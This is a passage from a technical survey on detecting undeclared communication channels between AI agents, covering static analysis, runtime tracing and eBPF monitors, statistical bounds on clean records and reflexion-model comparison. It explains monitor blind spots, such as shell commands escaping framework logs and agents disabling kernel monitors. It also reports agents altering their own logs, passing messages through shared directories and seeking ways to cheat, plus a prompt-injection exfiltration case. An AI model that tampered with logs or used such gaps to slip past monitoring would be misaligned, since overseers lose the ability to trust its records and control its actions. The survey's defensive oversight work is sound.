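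Some of these omissions are intentional. In *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), Livshits and colleagues write that they know of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that avoids deliberately unsound choices. Realistic tools over-approximate common language features and under-approximate a few difficult ones. For example, an analysis may treat JavaScript's `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code, as doing nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. Livshits and colleagues call such analyses "soundy" and ask researchers to list what their analyses leave out. They accept the omissions because covering every feature soundly usually makes the result too imprecise to use, and often too large to compute. Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens gives the example that when an analysis cannot determine a class name, returning every possible class would be too imprecise.

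The paper counts security analyses among the uses that tolerate unsoundness. That is reasonable for a tool that looks for bugs, because each bug it finds is useful even if it misses others. But a single missed edge could make a claim that no undeclared channel exists false. Anyone making that claim needs at least a list of the places where the analysis was incomplete, and Rafieian and colleagues show that a tool can produce much of that list. They added warnings to the three tools at the points where each had dropped a call. In tests on programs that had not been used to develop the warnings, the warnings flagged between 74% and 92% of the missing calls.

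### AgentFlow

General call-graph tools also don't model the concepts that agent frameworks add. For example, a handoff in the OpenAI Agents SDK is a constructor argument, and nothing in Python marks it as a route between agents. Wang and colleagues' tool, AgentFlow, therefore has rules for 143 constructs in five frameworks.

Its graph has six types of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools and other actions that an agent can invoke), memory states and control policies such as a requirement for human approval. It also has three kinds of edge:

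- Component edges record what belongs to what, such as an agent and its model. They have no direction.
- Control-flow edges record possible transfers of execution, from an agent to a tool or to another agent. If a policy guards the transfer, the edge passes through the policy's node.
- Data-flow edges record possible movements of information: from a prompt to an agent, to and from a tool, to and from a memory state, and directly between agents.

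Checking declared channels requires both the data-flow and control-flow edges between agents, because a handoff affects whether the second agent receives anything. Component edges alone are not enough, because the claim being checked is about directed connections.

The program used earlier to introduce AgentFlow has one agent that searches the web and another that sends e-mail. AgentFlow first reduces the source code to short facts, such as that `ResearchAgent` may transfer to `OpsAgent`. It uses the facts about each agent to derive local edges, such as the one from `ResearchAgent` to its search tool. The e-mail tool is set to always require approval, so the control path runs from `OpsAgent` through the approval policy to the tool. AgentFlow then connects the agents to each other. For the handoff, it adds a control-flow edge and a data-flow edge from `ResearchAgent` to `OpsAgent`. It treats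 the shared session as a memory state, which connects any agent that writes to it with any agent that reads from it.

Lifting this graph gives the edge `ResearchAgent`→`OpsAgent`, which a designer who approved the handoff would expect. If both agents read and write the session, it also gives `OpsAgent`→`ResearchAgent`, because whatever `OpsAgent` writes there is available to `ResearchAgent` on its next run. No handoff runs in that direction, so an engineer could easily leave this edge out of the design.

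Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, of which 3,823 use LangChain or LangGraph, 947 CrewAI, 442 the OpenAI Agents SDK, 146 LlamaIndex and 41 Semantic Kernel. They compared AgentFlow with two earlier tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, on a sample of 60 projects. AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. For Agentic Radar the two medians were 2.5 and 2, and for Agent-Wiz they were 4 and 0. Both earlier tools read the syntax tree without tracing names back to objects, and neither models data flow.

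### Edge counts and recall

These medians do not show whether AgentFlow finds a larger share of the real edges. Part of the difference arises because 1,222 of AgentFlow's 2,834 edges are data-flow edges, which the other two tools never report, and because Agentic Radar could not analyse 29 of the 60 projects. Some of the extra edges may also be false. Among the microservice tools, Attack Graph Generator reported 711 connections and Code2DFD reported 347, but their recall was almost the same because 432 of the 711 did not exist.

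Measuring recall requires an independent list of the real edges. Wang and colleagues inspected the sampled projects for errors but did not report recall for the graph. Their closest figures come from a related task, finding agents in which text from a prompt can reach a dangerous tool. Among 100 agents that had powerful tools and that AgentFlow had not flagged, they found nine missed risks. The causes included tools that the program attaches at run time and custom orchestration code. These figures don't measure how many edges AgentFlow misses, since one agent may have many edges and AgentFlow may miss an edge without missing a risk.

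AgentFlow did better on false reports in the same audit. Of 100 reports, 73 were correct, and another 25 traced a valid path to a tool that turned out to be harmless, such as a read-only database query. The code therefore did permit the flow in 98 cases. This is good evidence that the paths AgentFlow reports exist in the code, but little evidence about the paths it does not report.

Other recent tools analyse agent programs for different purposes. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for endless loops. It reports that AgentProof verifies the structure of workflow graphs and that AgentRaft builds call graphs across tools to find excessive data exposure. One could estimate the recall of any of these graphs by running the programs and counting the observed flows missing from the static graph, as Samhi and colleagues did for Android.

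Robotics researchers have measured recall on a comparable problem, recovering the architecture of ROS 2 systems. ROS 2 is a framework for robot software in which components publish messages under named topics and other components subscribe to them, so sender and receiver need not name each other. Launch files decide which components start and can rename the topics. *Modeling and Recovering Hierarchical Structural Architectures of ROS 2 Systems* (Benchat, Briechle and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid method in which fixed rules extract the individual components and language-model agents reconstruct how the launch files combine them. On a synthetic system of 665 lines, the combined structure had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.75. On about 14,000 lines taken from Autoware, a much larger codebase, precision was 1.0 and recall 0.35, though this result is based on only two diagrams.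 Everything in the structure recovered from Autoware was correct, but about two thirds of the real structure was missing, and a reader could not have noticed this from the diagrams alone.

### When agents choose their routes at run time

Better rules could fill many of these gaps. A different limit applies even to a perfect tool, because agents choose some of their routes while they run. The argument has four premises:

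1. Who receives information from whom depends on choices made at run time.
2. The code and configuration do not determine those choices.
3. An over-approximation has to include every route that an agent could choose.
4. An agent with a general tool could choose a route to nearly any other agent.

It follows that an over-approximation contains nearly every pair of agents, whatever the agents actually do.

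At run time, a model's output may select the next agent or the file that a tool writes. A tool registry, a list from which a program obtains its tools when it starts or while it runs, may include tools added after the analysis. An agent may also create further agents, so the graph has no fixed set of nodes. The program may start a thousand workers from one definition, and a graph with one node per definition can show a message between two of them only as a loop from that node to itself.

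Wang and colleagues accept the second and third premises for their own tool, AgentFlow, which is why it over-approximates. This is a minor problem when there are two or three listed options. It is a larger problem with a general tool such as a shell, which runs any command the agent writes. An agent with a shell can write any file and contact any network address that its account allows. If another agent can read one of those files or addresses, the two have a possible channel.

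Suppose ten agents have shells on the same machine. There are 10 × 9 = 90 directed edges between them, and the design declares 12. The analysis reports the other 78 as possible undeclared channels. This list is the same whether three of those edges carry information or none do, so it doesn't show which ones are in use. An engineer could have produced it without reading any code, by subtracting the declared edges from the set of all edges.

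The analysis can avoid this only by becoming unsound. It can treat a shell as a tool that takes a command and returns text, as soundy analyses do with `eval`. AgentFlow's graph describes tools at about this level of detail, and Wang and colleagues say that what happens inside a tool requires a separate analysis. The analysis then finds no path between two agents with separate shell tools on one disk, and the number of suspects from shells falls from 78 to zero, though neither number can be used to tell which agents communicate.

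One could object that the 78 suspects are real edges. If a real edge is one that could carry information in some possible run, and the shells permit all 90, then the system lacks communication integrity and the analysis has correctly refuted the claim. OpenAI's repository supports this objection. Its shared login let every agent write files that the others could read, so comparing the access rules with the design before the first agent left a note would have led to the correct and useful finding that every pair was connected.

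Static analysis can determine whether a system prevents undeclared flows between agents. If it doesn't, someone has to observe the running system to learn which flows occur. A list of the possible undeclared flows is therefore useful to designers who believed that something kept the agents apart, because they learn from it that only the models' own choices do. It adds nothing for designers who knowingly gave every agent a shell and want to know whether any agent has misused it.

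### Designs that keep static results informative

The fourth premise is the weak one, because a developer can choose which tools an agent has and what those tools can reach. Run-time choice is harmless if every option is declared. In the example system, the Planner's model may select either the Researcher or the Writer because the design permits both edges. Wang and colleagues likewise handle dynamic routing where the code lists the possible next agents.

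Restricted tools limit the routes through shared resources. A search function that reads one fixed index and writes nothing cannot carry a message, whatever query the model sends. A function that fetches any web address is much closer to a shell, because the agent can put information in the address. The tool's code has to enforce the restriction, because an over-approximation includes every edge the code allows, even if the prompt tells the agent to write only to one folder.

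An agent can keep its shell if the deployment limits what the shell can reach. Suppose each of the ten agents runs in its own container with its own disk, and the network carries only declared messages. The shell can then do anything inside the container but has no undeclared route out of it. The deployment file and the access rules show this, so a tool that reads only agent code would miss it. If k of the agents share a disk that all of them can read and write, the sharing adds at most k(k − 1) suspect pairs. For three agents that is at most six, few enough to check by hand. If all ten share the disk, there are 78 suspect pairs, which is all 90 possible pairs less the 12 declared.

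Static results are therefore informative for a fixed set of agents with listed routes, narrow tools and separate storage, such as a pipeline that processes insurance claims. They are also informative for systems that create agents from templates, if each new agent gets its own storage and only the connections its template declares. They are much less informative for coding agents that share a machine, systems that load tools from an open registry, and workers that inherit a common login. Developers often choose those designs because the tasks require them. For example, OpenAI's agents had to install packages, and permission to do so was enough to open a channel.

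Even in a restricted design, the result covers only the resources that the rules model. It leaves out, for example, delays on a shared processor and new routes that an agent opens by following instructions in a permitted message. In the example system, if an engineer gives the Checker its own cache folder and repeats the analysis, both undeclared edges should disappear. The result then applies to the system described in the deployment file, not to changes that an administrator later makes by hand.

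## Recovering the architecture from a running system

An engineer who records the agents while they work can find a folder that an administrator opened by hand last week and see which of 78 possible routes the agents use, neither of which is possible by analyzing files. The resulting graph covers only the recorded runs, so it usually misses some real edges. How many it misses depends on where the engineer placed the recorder and how long the recorder ran.

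### From events to edges

A trace is a time-ordered record of events from one run. An entry such as "the Researcher's process wrote a file at 10:02" records only the sending side of a possible edge. To establish the edge, the engineer also needs an event on the receiving side and a reason to believe that the first event affected the second.

Distributed tracing uses identifiers to link related operations. Each operation produces a record called a span, which holds the operation's start and end times, the span's own ID and the ID of the trace it belongs to. When the Planner calls the Researcher, it sends both IDs with the request, and the Researcher's span stores the Planner's span ID as its "parent". Software can then link the two spans even if the agents run on different machines.

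OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises the names and formats of such records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define operations for creating an agent, invoking one and executing a tool. A span can also record the agent's name and identifier, the conversation and the data source, which helps an engineer match records to the agents in the declared graph.

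These conventions are still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists additions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including conventions for the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect agents to tools) and a span for invoking a whole workflow. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Older instrumentation is supposed to keep its old format by default, so two frameworks may record the same call differently.

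Parent links record who called whom, which differs from who informed whom. If the Planner calls the Researcher and waits for an answer, the answer carries information back, so the recovered graph gains a Researcher→Planner edge that the design doesn't include. If a workflow program instead calls the Researcher and passes its notes to the Writer in a second call, both spans have the workflow as their parent. No link then joins the Researcher to the Writer, even though this declared channel is in constant use. To find the channel, an engineer has to compare the text that left the Researcher with the text that reached the Writer, but the OpenTelemetry conventions make recording message text optional.

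The identifier also reaches a process only if some program passes it on. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) points out that a file does not automatically carry the identifier to an independent process that reads the file later. If the Researcher fetches an article on Tuesday and the Checker gets the cached copy on Thursday, the two events appear in unrelated traces unless the cache's developer stores the identifier with each document.

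### Inferring links from timing

Some components pass no identifier. In *Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes*, Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues (2003) studied systems made of software from several vendors, for which source code was usually unavailable. They recorded the messages between components, without changing the programs or interpreting the messages, and used the timing of the messages to infer which ones had caused others.

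One of the paper's two algorithms works on calls and returns. According to Zuyu Zhang's summary, it pairs each call with its return, scores the calls that could have caused that call, and picks the best candidate. For example, if the Planner's call to the Writer lasts from second 0 to second 30, and the Writer calls the Checker from second 12 to second 20, the first call could have caused the second because the second fits inside it. If the Planner has two calls to the Writer open at once, either could have caused the call to the Checker, so the algorithm uses the scores to choose between them. The scores take into account delays across the whole trace. The other algorithm uses signal processing to look for regular delays between traffic on one connection and traffic on another.

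*WAP5* (2006) extended this kind of inference to wide-area networks and tried it on two content-distribution networks and an incident-monitoring system. *TraceWeaver* (2024) applied timing inference to microservices and narrowed the candidates with call graphs from test environments.

A recorded message between two agents includes its sender and receiver, so the connection between them doesn't have to be inferred. When messages pass through an intermediary such as a queue, timing can help show which agents are connected. If the queue regularly delivers a message to the Checker 40 milliseconds after the Researcher adds one, the two events are probably connected, but a scheduler that always starts one agent just after the other would produce the same delay.

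Aguilera and colleagues were looking for bottlenecks, which can be found despite a few wrong links. In a conformance check, each wrong link may be a false violation, so a link inferred from timing needs confirmation. Timing is also little help with the document cache, because a second or a week may pass between one agent's visit and another's.

### Rules that turn events into connections

*Discovering Architectures from Running Systems* (Schmerl, Aldrich and colleagues, 2006) presents DiscoTect, a tool that translates the events a running program produces, such as creating an object or opening a file, into an architecture of components and connections. An engineer writes rules, called mappings, that specify which low-level events amount to an architectural event, such as a new connection. The rules rely on regularities in how developers implement a given style of architecture. Design tools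 can then compare the resulting architecture with the intended one.

A rule often needs several events that occur at different times, with unrelated events in between. Schmerl, Garlan and Yan therefore define the mapping language with coloured Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens that carry data wait until a step has everything it needs. A mapping for the example cache might have two parts:

1. When process p writes file f in the cache folder, store the pair (p, f) in place of any earlier pair for f.
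2. When process q reads f, and the stored writer p belongs to another agent, add an edge from p's agent to q's agent.

The pair can stay in storage from Tuesday to Thursday, so this rule finds Researcher→Checker where parent links and timing do not. If the Planner replaces the document on Wednesday, the rule gives Planner→Checker instead. For files that agents append to, the rule has to record every writer, because the reader receives text from all of them.

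Someone still has to think of the cache folder before writing such a rule. Marmsoler and Petrovska generate events from the design instead of choosing them by hand. These include an event for each type of component that becomes active and events for each port (a named point where a component sends or receives). Monitors can then use the events to check, for instance, the order of messages. This suits systems whose components come and go at run time. But the example design has no port for the cache, so the generated instrumentation would never record its use. An engineer looking for undeclared channels has to record events that aren't in the design.

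### Where to record

An observation point is where a recorder collects events. In a multi-agent system, the main options are the framework, a tool gateway, the network and the operating system. A tool gateway is a server that relays the agents' tool calls, so it can log calls from agents built with different frameworks. In the example, the cache is a folder that the Researcher's and Checker's containers both mount.

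| Observation point | Edges it shows | Edges it misses | Result for the example cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Handoffs and calls between agents; use of shared tools that it logs | Effects of a tool or shell command after the call | Two calls to the fetch function, but no sign that the second returned a stored copy |
| Tool gateway | Flows through any tool behind the gateway | Handoffs inside a framework; direct access to files and addresses | Nothing, unless the developers move the cache behind the gateway |
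| Network | Messages between containers and machines, including those from uninstrumented programs | Flows through local files and memory; the content of encrypted messages | Nothing, because the folder is on a local disk |
| Operating system | Flows between processes through files, and connections to other machines | Exchanges inside one process; what happens on other machines | One process writes the file and another reads it |

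*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single shell command is enough to escape the framework's view. The framework logs that the agent ran the command, but if the command starts a script that writes ten files and contacts a server, the framework doesn't log those actions. An agent can therefore bypass the log by accident as well as on purpose.

Recording in the operating system can miss communication between agents that share a process. OpenTelemetry cites LangChain and CrewAI agents as examples that run inside the calling process. If all four agents in the example shared one process, the operating system would show that process reading and writing its own files, and the recovered graph would have no edges. Of the four records, only the framework's log would then distinguish the Researcher from the Checker.

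Network records have a similar problem with shared services such as OpenAI's repository. If the cache were a server with encrypted connections, a network recorder would show only that both agents connect to it. An engineer would need the server's log to learn whether the Checker had read the Researcher's notes.

An engineer can take the union of the edges reported by several recorders. If every recorder reports only real edges, the union also contains only real edges, and it can include edges that any single recorder misses. The engineer has to match the different names that the recorders use for the same agent. An agent may appear as "Checker" in the framework's records, as process 4182 in the operating system's and as an address in the network's, and a wrong match attaches an edge to the wrong agent.

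### Monitoring agents from the operating system

Recent monitoring tools for agents use eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that runs small, pre-checked programs whenever a chosen event occurs. An engineer can use it to record file access and process creation without changing the agents.

AgentSight collects two streams. One is the text that passes between an agent and its language model, copied at the functions that encrypt and decrypt it. The other is kernel events, such as starting a program or opening a file. AgentSight links the streams using three clues: whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action followed a model response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, address or command in the response reappears in the action. A second language model then checks the combined trace for anything suspicious.

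Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three programming tasks. It added 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% to the running time, an average of 2.9%. They ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without it, and the 4.9% increase was 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds. A language model's response time can easily vary by that much, so the slowdown is probably small, but these measurements don't establish it to the nearest percentage point.

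The evidence that AgentSight can detect problems comes from three case studies. In the first, a web page contained hidden instructions that made an agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In another, the second model identified an agent that kept repeating a failing search. The last case is the closest to a search for undeclared channels. Six agents worked on the same code, and the trace of 3,153 events showed that they sometimes delayed one another by locking files. Lampson used this kind of lock to leak a salary, but here the locks affected other agents without anyone intending to send a message. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates, so these cases don't show how many such dependencies AgentSight misses.

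AgentSight records file events, but according to Cui and colleagues its published design doesn't specify how to follow information from a written file to an independent process that reads the file later. Their own tool, Agent-Warden, does this with a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes and files and whose edges show where something may have come from. Every node has a mark, which is 1 if the node is connected to a monitored agent and 0 otherwise. Agent-Warden updates the marks by four rules:

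- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- A marked file marks any process that reads it.
- A marked process that ends marks the process that started it.

For an event that leads from node u to node v, the rules all come to the same calculation:

new mark of v = old mark of v OR mark of u

No event clears a mark, and a renamed file keeps its mark. In the example, the Researcher's process marks the file when it writes the article, and the Checker's process becomes marked when it reads the file. But the Checker may also become marked by reading the Writer's draft, if the Writer has read the notes and saved the draft as a file. So the mark alone can't distinguish a permitted relay from an undeclared channel. An engineer has to search the individual events, which Agent-Warden also reports, for a path from the Researcher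 to the Checker with no third agent on it.

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden on a scripted case. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, a second program renamed the file, and an unrelated monitoring script on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a widely used application-level tracing tool, recorded the agent's own activity but could not connect it to the later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the complete chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two computers and two ways of storing the marks. The test shows that the rules work for a known flow through a file, but it doesn't measure how many of the flows between freely acting agents the tool would find.

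Running time increased by 0.2% to 1.1% on a desktop processor and by 3.5% on a slower ARM processor, in a workload of 1,000 rapid cycles of starting programs and handling files. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, so their relative slowdown may be smaller.

Agent-Warden doesn't record pipes, sockets, shared memory or network connections, so it would miss an ordinary message between two containers. It also misses timing channels and memory-mapped file reads. Its marks on files last only while the kernel keeps the file's record in memory. They survived a gap of tens of seconds in the test, but in the example, a restart on Wednesday would erase the link between Tuesday's write and Thursday's read.

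Some of its links may also be false, because the rule for a process that ends marks the parent even if the parent never used the result. A graph built with this rule can therefore both miss real links and include false ones, and an engineer should confirm any undeclared link that depends on the rule.

### Who writes the trace

Framework logging runs in the agent's own process, usually under the same account. An agent with a shell may be able to stop the logger, edit its file or give it false entries. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in OpenAI's July tests had altered parts of their own records. An agent that doesn't tamper with the log may still start a program that doesn't load the logging code.

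A recorder outside the agent's process is harder to alter because the agent must first break into something else. According to Cui and colleagues, this protection depends on the kernel, the eBPF system and the program that loads the monitor all remaining trustworthy, and on the agent not having kernel privileges. An agent with administrator rights could switch such a monitor off, so Zheng and colleagues go too far in describing the kernel and network boundaries as tamper-proof. Sending each record immediately to a machine that the agents cannot reach at least protects what the monitor recorded before it was switched off.

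Whether an agent could have altered a trace matters most when the trace shows nothing wrong. An undeclared edge in an agent's own log deserves attention, since an agent seldom has a reason to invent one, but the lack of such an edge is weak evidence if the agent could have removed it. Comparing the agent's log with one kept outside its control, such as the kernel's, can help, because a file access that appears only in the kernel's log points either to a gap in the framework's logging or to tampering.

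### What a clean record proves

Suppose an engineer records 300 runs and the edge Researcher→Checker never appears. If the edge occurs in a fraction q of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of never seeing it is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The 95% upper bound on the edge's rate is therefore about 1% per run. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would find no use of the edge. The test result is compatible with up to about 100 uses of the edge in 10,000 deployed runs.

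| Recorded runs without the edge | 95% upper bound on its rate | Uses still compatible with the test, per 10,000 deployed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 300 | 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

For more than a few dozen runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. Lowering it to one use in a deployment of 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 test runs, three times as many as the deployment itself, so it makes more sense to keep recording after deployment. The same bound applies to all seven undeclared edges of the example together. If none of them appeared in 300 runs, at most about 1% of runs use any of them.

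The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble deployment. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that looked for ways to cheat through OpenAI's repository had usually been given an impossible task, so 300 runs on solvable tasks could have shown no undeclared communication even though the channel was open. The engineer would also have to empty the cache before each run to make the runs independent, but then the Checker could never receive a document that the Researcher had fetched in an earlier run, as routinely happens in deployment. Leaving the cache alone makes the test realistic, but the runs then affect one another. The engineer could instead treat each week of operation as a single run and empty the cache between weeks, but 300 such runs would take almost six years on one copy of the system.

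The bound also assumes that the monitor would have recorded the edge if it had occurred. If the monitor catches each occurrence with probability s, the bound rises to about 1%/s, which is only 1.1% when s is 0.9. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. But gaps in monitoring are seldom random. A network recorder never records a flow through a local folder, so s is 0 and even a million clean runs would not bound how often the Checker reads the notes.

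An engineer can measure s for a route by writing a file from the Researcher's container, reading it from the Checker's, and checking whether the edge appears. Agent-Warden's 120 successes came from a test of this kind, and the same formula gives an upper bound of about 2.5% on its failure rate for that one scripted flow. The result doesn't apply to pipes or sockets, which Agent-Warden doesn't record.

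### Recording less

Recording everything is expensive, and it copies private data into a new place. For example, AgentSight captures everything an agent exchanges with its model, including any customer documents. Reading the records also costs money. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access during their investigation, which relied heavily on AI agents to read the long transcripts.

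Operators can record only a random sample of runs. If they record 1,000 of 10,000 deployed runs and find no undeclared edge, the upper bound on the share of runs with one is 0.3%, or about 30 runs. That bound may be acceptable for a channel that does a little harm each time. Sampling is a poor way to catch a single damaging message, because there is a 90% chance that the message falls in an unrecorded run.

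Sampling works even less well for channels that connect different runs. The Researcher may store a document in one run and the Checker may fetch it in another. If operators record each run independently with 10% probability, they capture both the store and the fetch only 1% of the time. They can avoid this by recording every access to shared stores and sampling everything else.

Another reply is to record only metadata: which agent acted, when, on which file or tool, and how much data it moved. The OpenTelemetry conventions are close to this approach, since they make message text and system instructions opt-in. Metadata can show that the Checker read a file that the Researcher wrote, but not whether the file held an encyclopaedia article or the Researcher's notes. It also can't link the Researcher to the Writer when a workflow program passes text between them.

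Metadata can also contain private information, such as customers' names in file names or search terms in web addresses. In OpenAI's repository, agents wrote their messages into directory names, so a recorder that kept paths and discarded file contents would have captured most of the conversation, unless the operator had removed the names to protect privacy.

Sometimes no record survives except the final text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case. Each agent uses a secret key to slightly bias its choice of words, so that an auditor who holds the keys can later work out which agent wrote which part of the text. The method needs the agents' cooperation when they write. It recovers the order in which the agents' passages appear, and Nian and colleagues caution that this order need not match who communicated with whom. If the Checker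 read the Researcher's notes and then approved the draft without changing it, the final text would contain no passage by the Checker and no sign that the Checker had seen the notes.

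## Comparing the recovered graph with the declared one

Before comparing a trace or source code with the declared graph, an engineer has to map the processes, accounts and functions in it to agents. *Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) describes a method for both the mapping and the comparison, which engineers still use to check code against a design.

### The reflexion model

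Murphy and colleagues illustrate the method with a developer who knew Unix virtual-memory systems, which manage how programs use memory, but did not know the one in NetBSD. NetBSD had about 250,000 lines of C code. The developer worked in five steps:

1. He stated a high-level model, consisting of the modules he expected and the calls he expected between them.
2. He used a tool to extract a source model, a list of over 15,000 calls between functions.
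3. He wrote a map of seven lines that assigned functions to modules. One line assigned every function in a file with "pager" in its name to the module `Pager`.
4. A program replaced each function in the list with its module and compared the resulting edges with his model.
5. He examined the differences, refined what he had specified and ran the comparison again.

The program found calls from `FileSystem` to `Pager` that he had not expected. He looked at the individual calls that made up that edge and concluded that the file system used information from the pager for optimisation. He did several rounds of this in an hour.

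For a multi-agent system, the declared graph D is the high-level model, and the source model is a list of flows taken from code or traces. Let m(x) be the agent to which the map assigns item x, such as a process or an account. The recovered graph is then

R = {(m(x), m(y)) : the source model has a flow from x to y, and m(x) ≠ m(y)}

Suppose an engineer records the example system for a week. The agents pass work on without replying, and the Checker reads documents that the Researcher put in the cache. The comparison gives:

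| Result | Definition | Edges in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Convergences | In both D and R | Planner→Researcher, Researcher→Writer, Writer→Checker, Checker→Planner |
| Divergences | In R but not in D | Researcher→Checker |
| Absences | In D but not in R | Planner→Writer |

Only the divergence bears directly on the claim R ⊆ D, and if the recovery is right, it makes the claim false.

The absence of Planner→Writer may still be evidence that the recovery is incomplete. If the designers know that the Planner sends instructions for every draft, the recorder has missed a channel in constant use and might miss an undeclared channel of the same kind too. Murphy and colleagues warn that an absence can result from an incomplete map, and their tool lets the engineer look up the source items that the map left out.

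The cache isn't an agent, so the engineer has to decide how to represent it. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1997), in *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models*, give three ways to handle such a go-between. The engineer can add it to the design as a node, assign it to one or both of the components it connects, or preprocess the source model to find which components interact through it. The comparison above uses the last option, the lifting described earlier. If the engineer instead assigned the cache to the Checker, anything the Planner stored there would look like a message to the Checker, even if the Checker never read it.

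### Microsoft Excel

The best-known industrial use of the method was on Microsoft Excel, which then had about 1.2 million lines of C. A Microsoft engineer wanted to identify a component and extract it. His high-level model had 15 entities, and his source model had 119,637 calls and references to global data. The map between the two had 971 lines when Murphy and colleagues first reported the case, and it later grew to over 1,600 entries.

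*Reengineering with reflexion models* (Murphy and Notkin, 1997) describes an engineer who computed a first model in a day and refined it over four weeks. He estimated that he might have needed up to two years to learn the code equally well by other approaches. This was his guess, and nobody repeated the task another way to test it. He did use the results to plan the work, and he used the map to guide the extraction.

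Many differences were still unexamined after the four weeks, almost all in parts of Excel that didn't matter to his task. A University of Washington course slide quotes him as finding it "very easy to ignore stuff that is not interesting". Ignoring differences is useful for understanding a program, but risky for anyone who wants to claim that there are no undeclared channels, because any unexamined divergence may be one.

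Murphy and colleagues also report two uses that were closer to conformance checking. In a program-restructuring tool with a layered design, the method revealed a few places where modules broke the layering. An industrial partner used it on a 6,000-line C++ subsystem and found that the code fully matched the design documents.

This kind of result covers only the interactions in the source model. Both the NetBSD developer and the Excel engineer started with calls and later added references to global data, which changed the question from "who calls whom?" to "who communicates with whom?" For agents, the equivalent is to start with handoffs and then add communication through the cache.

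The 1997 extension lets the engineer distinguish these kinds of interaction by giving each edge a type. In a study of the gcc compiler, Murphy and colleagues declared that one module should *call* another. The tool reported an absence because the code had references to shared data between the two modules but no calls. Without types, the tool had counted those references as a convergence.

In the example, the designers might declare the Researcher→Checker edge only for messages about delays. If the Researcher then sent pages of notes on that edge, only a typed comparison would report them as a divergence.

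### How the mapping can hide a violation

Suppose the Researcher and the Checker run under one account, and the engineer maps that account to a single component called Research-and-Review. The flow through the cache starts and ends in that component, so it no longer appears as an edge between components. The divergence disappears from the comparison, even though the Checker still reads the same documents.

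The merger hides more than this one flow. The original design left out seven edges, so the check could have found seven violations. Now only Writer→Planner could still show up as a divergence. Researcher→Checker and Checker→Researcher have become internal flows, and the other four coincide with declared edges. For example, Writer→Researcher looks the same as the permitted Writer→Checker.

If the engineer merges components the same way in both graphs, merging can hide divergences but can't create them. A comparison that fails on the merged graphs would therefore also fail at the level of agents, but one that passes could still fail there.

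A partial map can also hide violations, because if it has no line for a process, R omits every flow to or from that process. Murphy and colleagues deliberately allow partial maps so that engineers don't have to map parts that don't matter. But a check for undeclared channels should not count as passed until every unmapped process or account has an explanation.

A mapping may also assign an item to the wrong component. *To Automatically Map Source Code Entities to Architectural Modules with Naive Bayes* (Olsson, Ericsson and Wingkvist, 2021) gives an example from JabRef, whose design lets the GUI module depend on the Logic module but not the reverse. JabRef's `StringChange` class has two dependencies on classes in GUI and three on classes in Logic. The two dependencies on GUI are divergences if `StringChange` belongs to Logic, but there are no divergences if it belongs to GUI.

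One of the tools that Olsson and colleagues tested, CountAttract, scores each possible placement. It starts from the class's total number of dependencies and subtracts those that would cross to another module. Divergent dependencies count in full, and permitted ones count with a weight φ between 0 and 1:

- score for GUI = 5 − 3φ
- score for Logic = 5 − 2 = 3

With φ = 1, GUI scores 2 and Logic scores 3, so the class goes to Logic and the check reports two divergences. With φ = 0, GUI scores 5 and Logic still scores 3, so the class goes to GUI and the check passes, as it does for any φ below 2/3. Olsson and colleagues describe a low φ as trusting that the code conforms to the architecture, but the check is meant to find out whether it does.

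The same thing could happen with agents. Suppose an unlabelled process reads both the Researcher's notes and the Writer's drafts. The design permits this if the process belongs to the Writer, but not if it belongs to the Checker. A tool that assumes the system follows its design would therefore assign the process to the Writer.

### Hierarchical and tool-assisted mapping

One way to address the merging problem is to let components contain smaller components. The engineer can start with a group such as Research-and-Review, then check the agents inside it. Koschke and Simon, in *Symphony Fallstudie*, used such a hierarchical reflexion model to compare two C compilers with a reference architecture from the literature. They had to map some of the code in units smaller than whole files. They consider the hierarchy essential for large systems but report no error rate for the mapping. A hierarchy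 helps only if the engineer checks the level at which the design separates the agents.

A tool can also do most of the mapping. In Christl and Koschke's procedure, a person maps some units by hand and a tool proposes places for the rest, leaving unclear cases to the person. Schmidt, MacDonell and Connor (2014) report in *An Automatic Architecture Reconstruction and Refactoring Framework* that the tool placed more than 90% of units correctly in Christl and Koschke's controlled experiments, but they doubt that it would do as well on a system that had drifted further from its design. Their doubt is reasonable, since a tool that places units by their dependencies will be misled by dependencies that shouldn't exist.

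It also matters which units people map by hand. Olsson and colleagues found earlier that, with under 10% of the units mapped by hand, a well-chosen sample raised the median performance of automatic mapping from about 24% to 45%.

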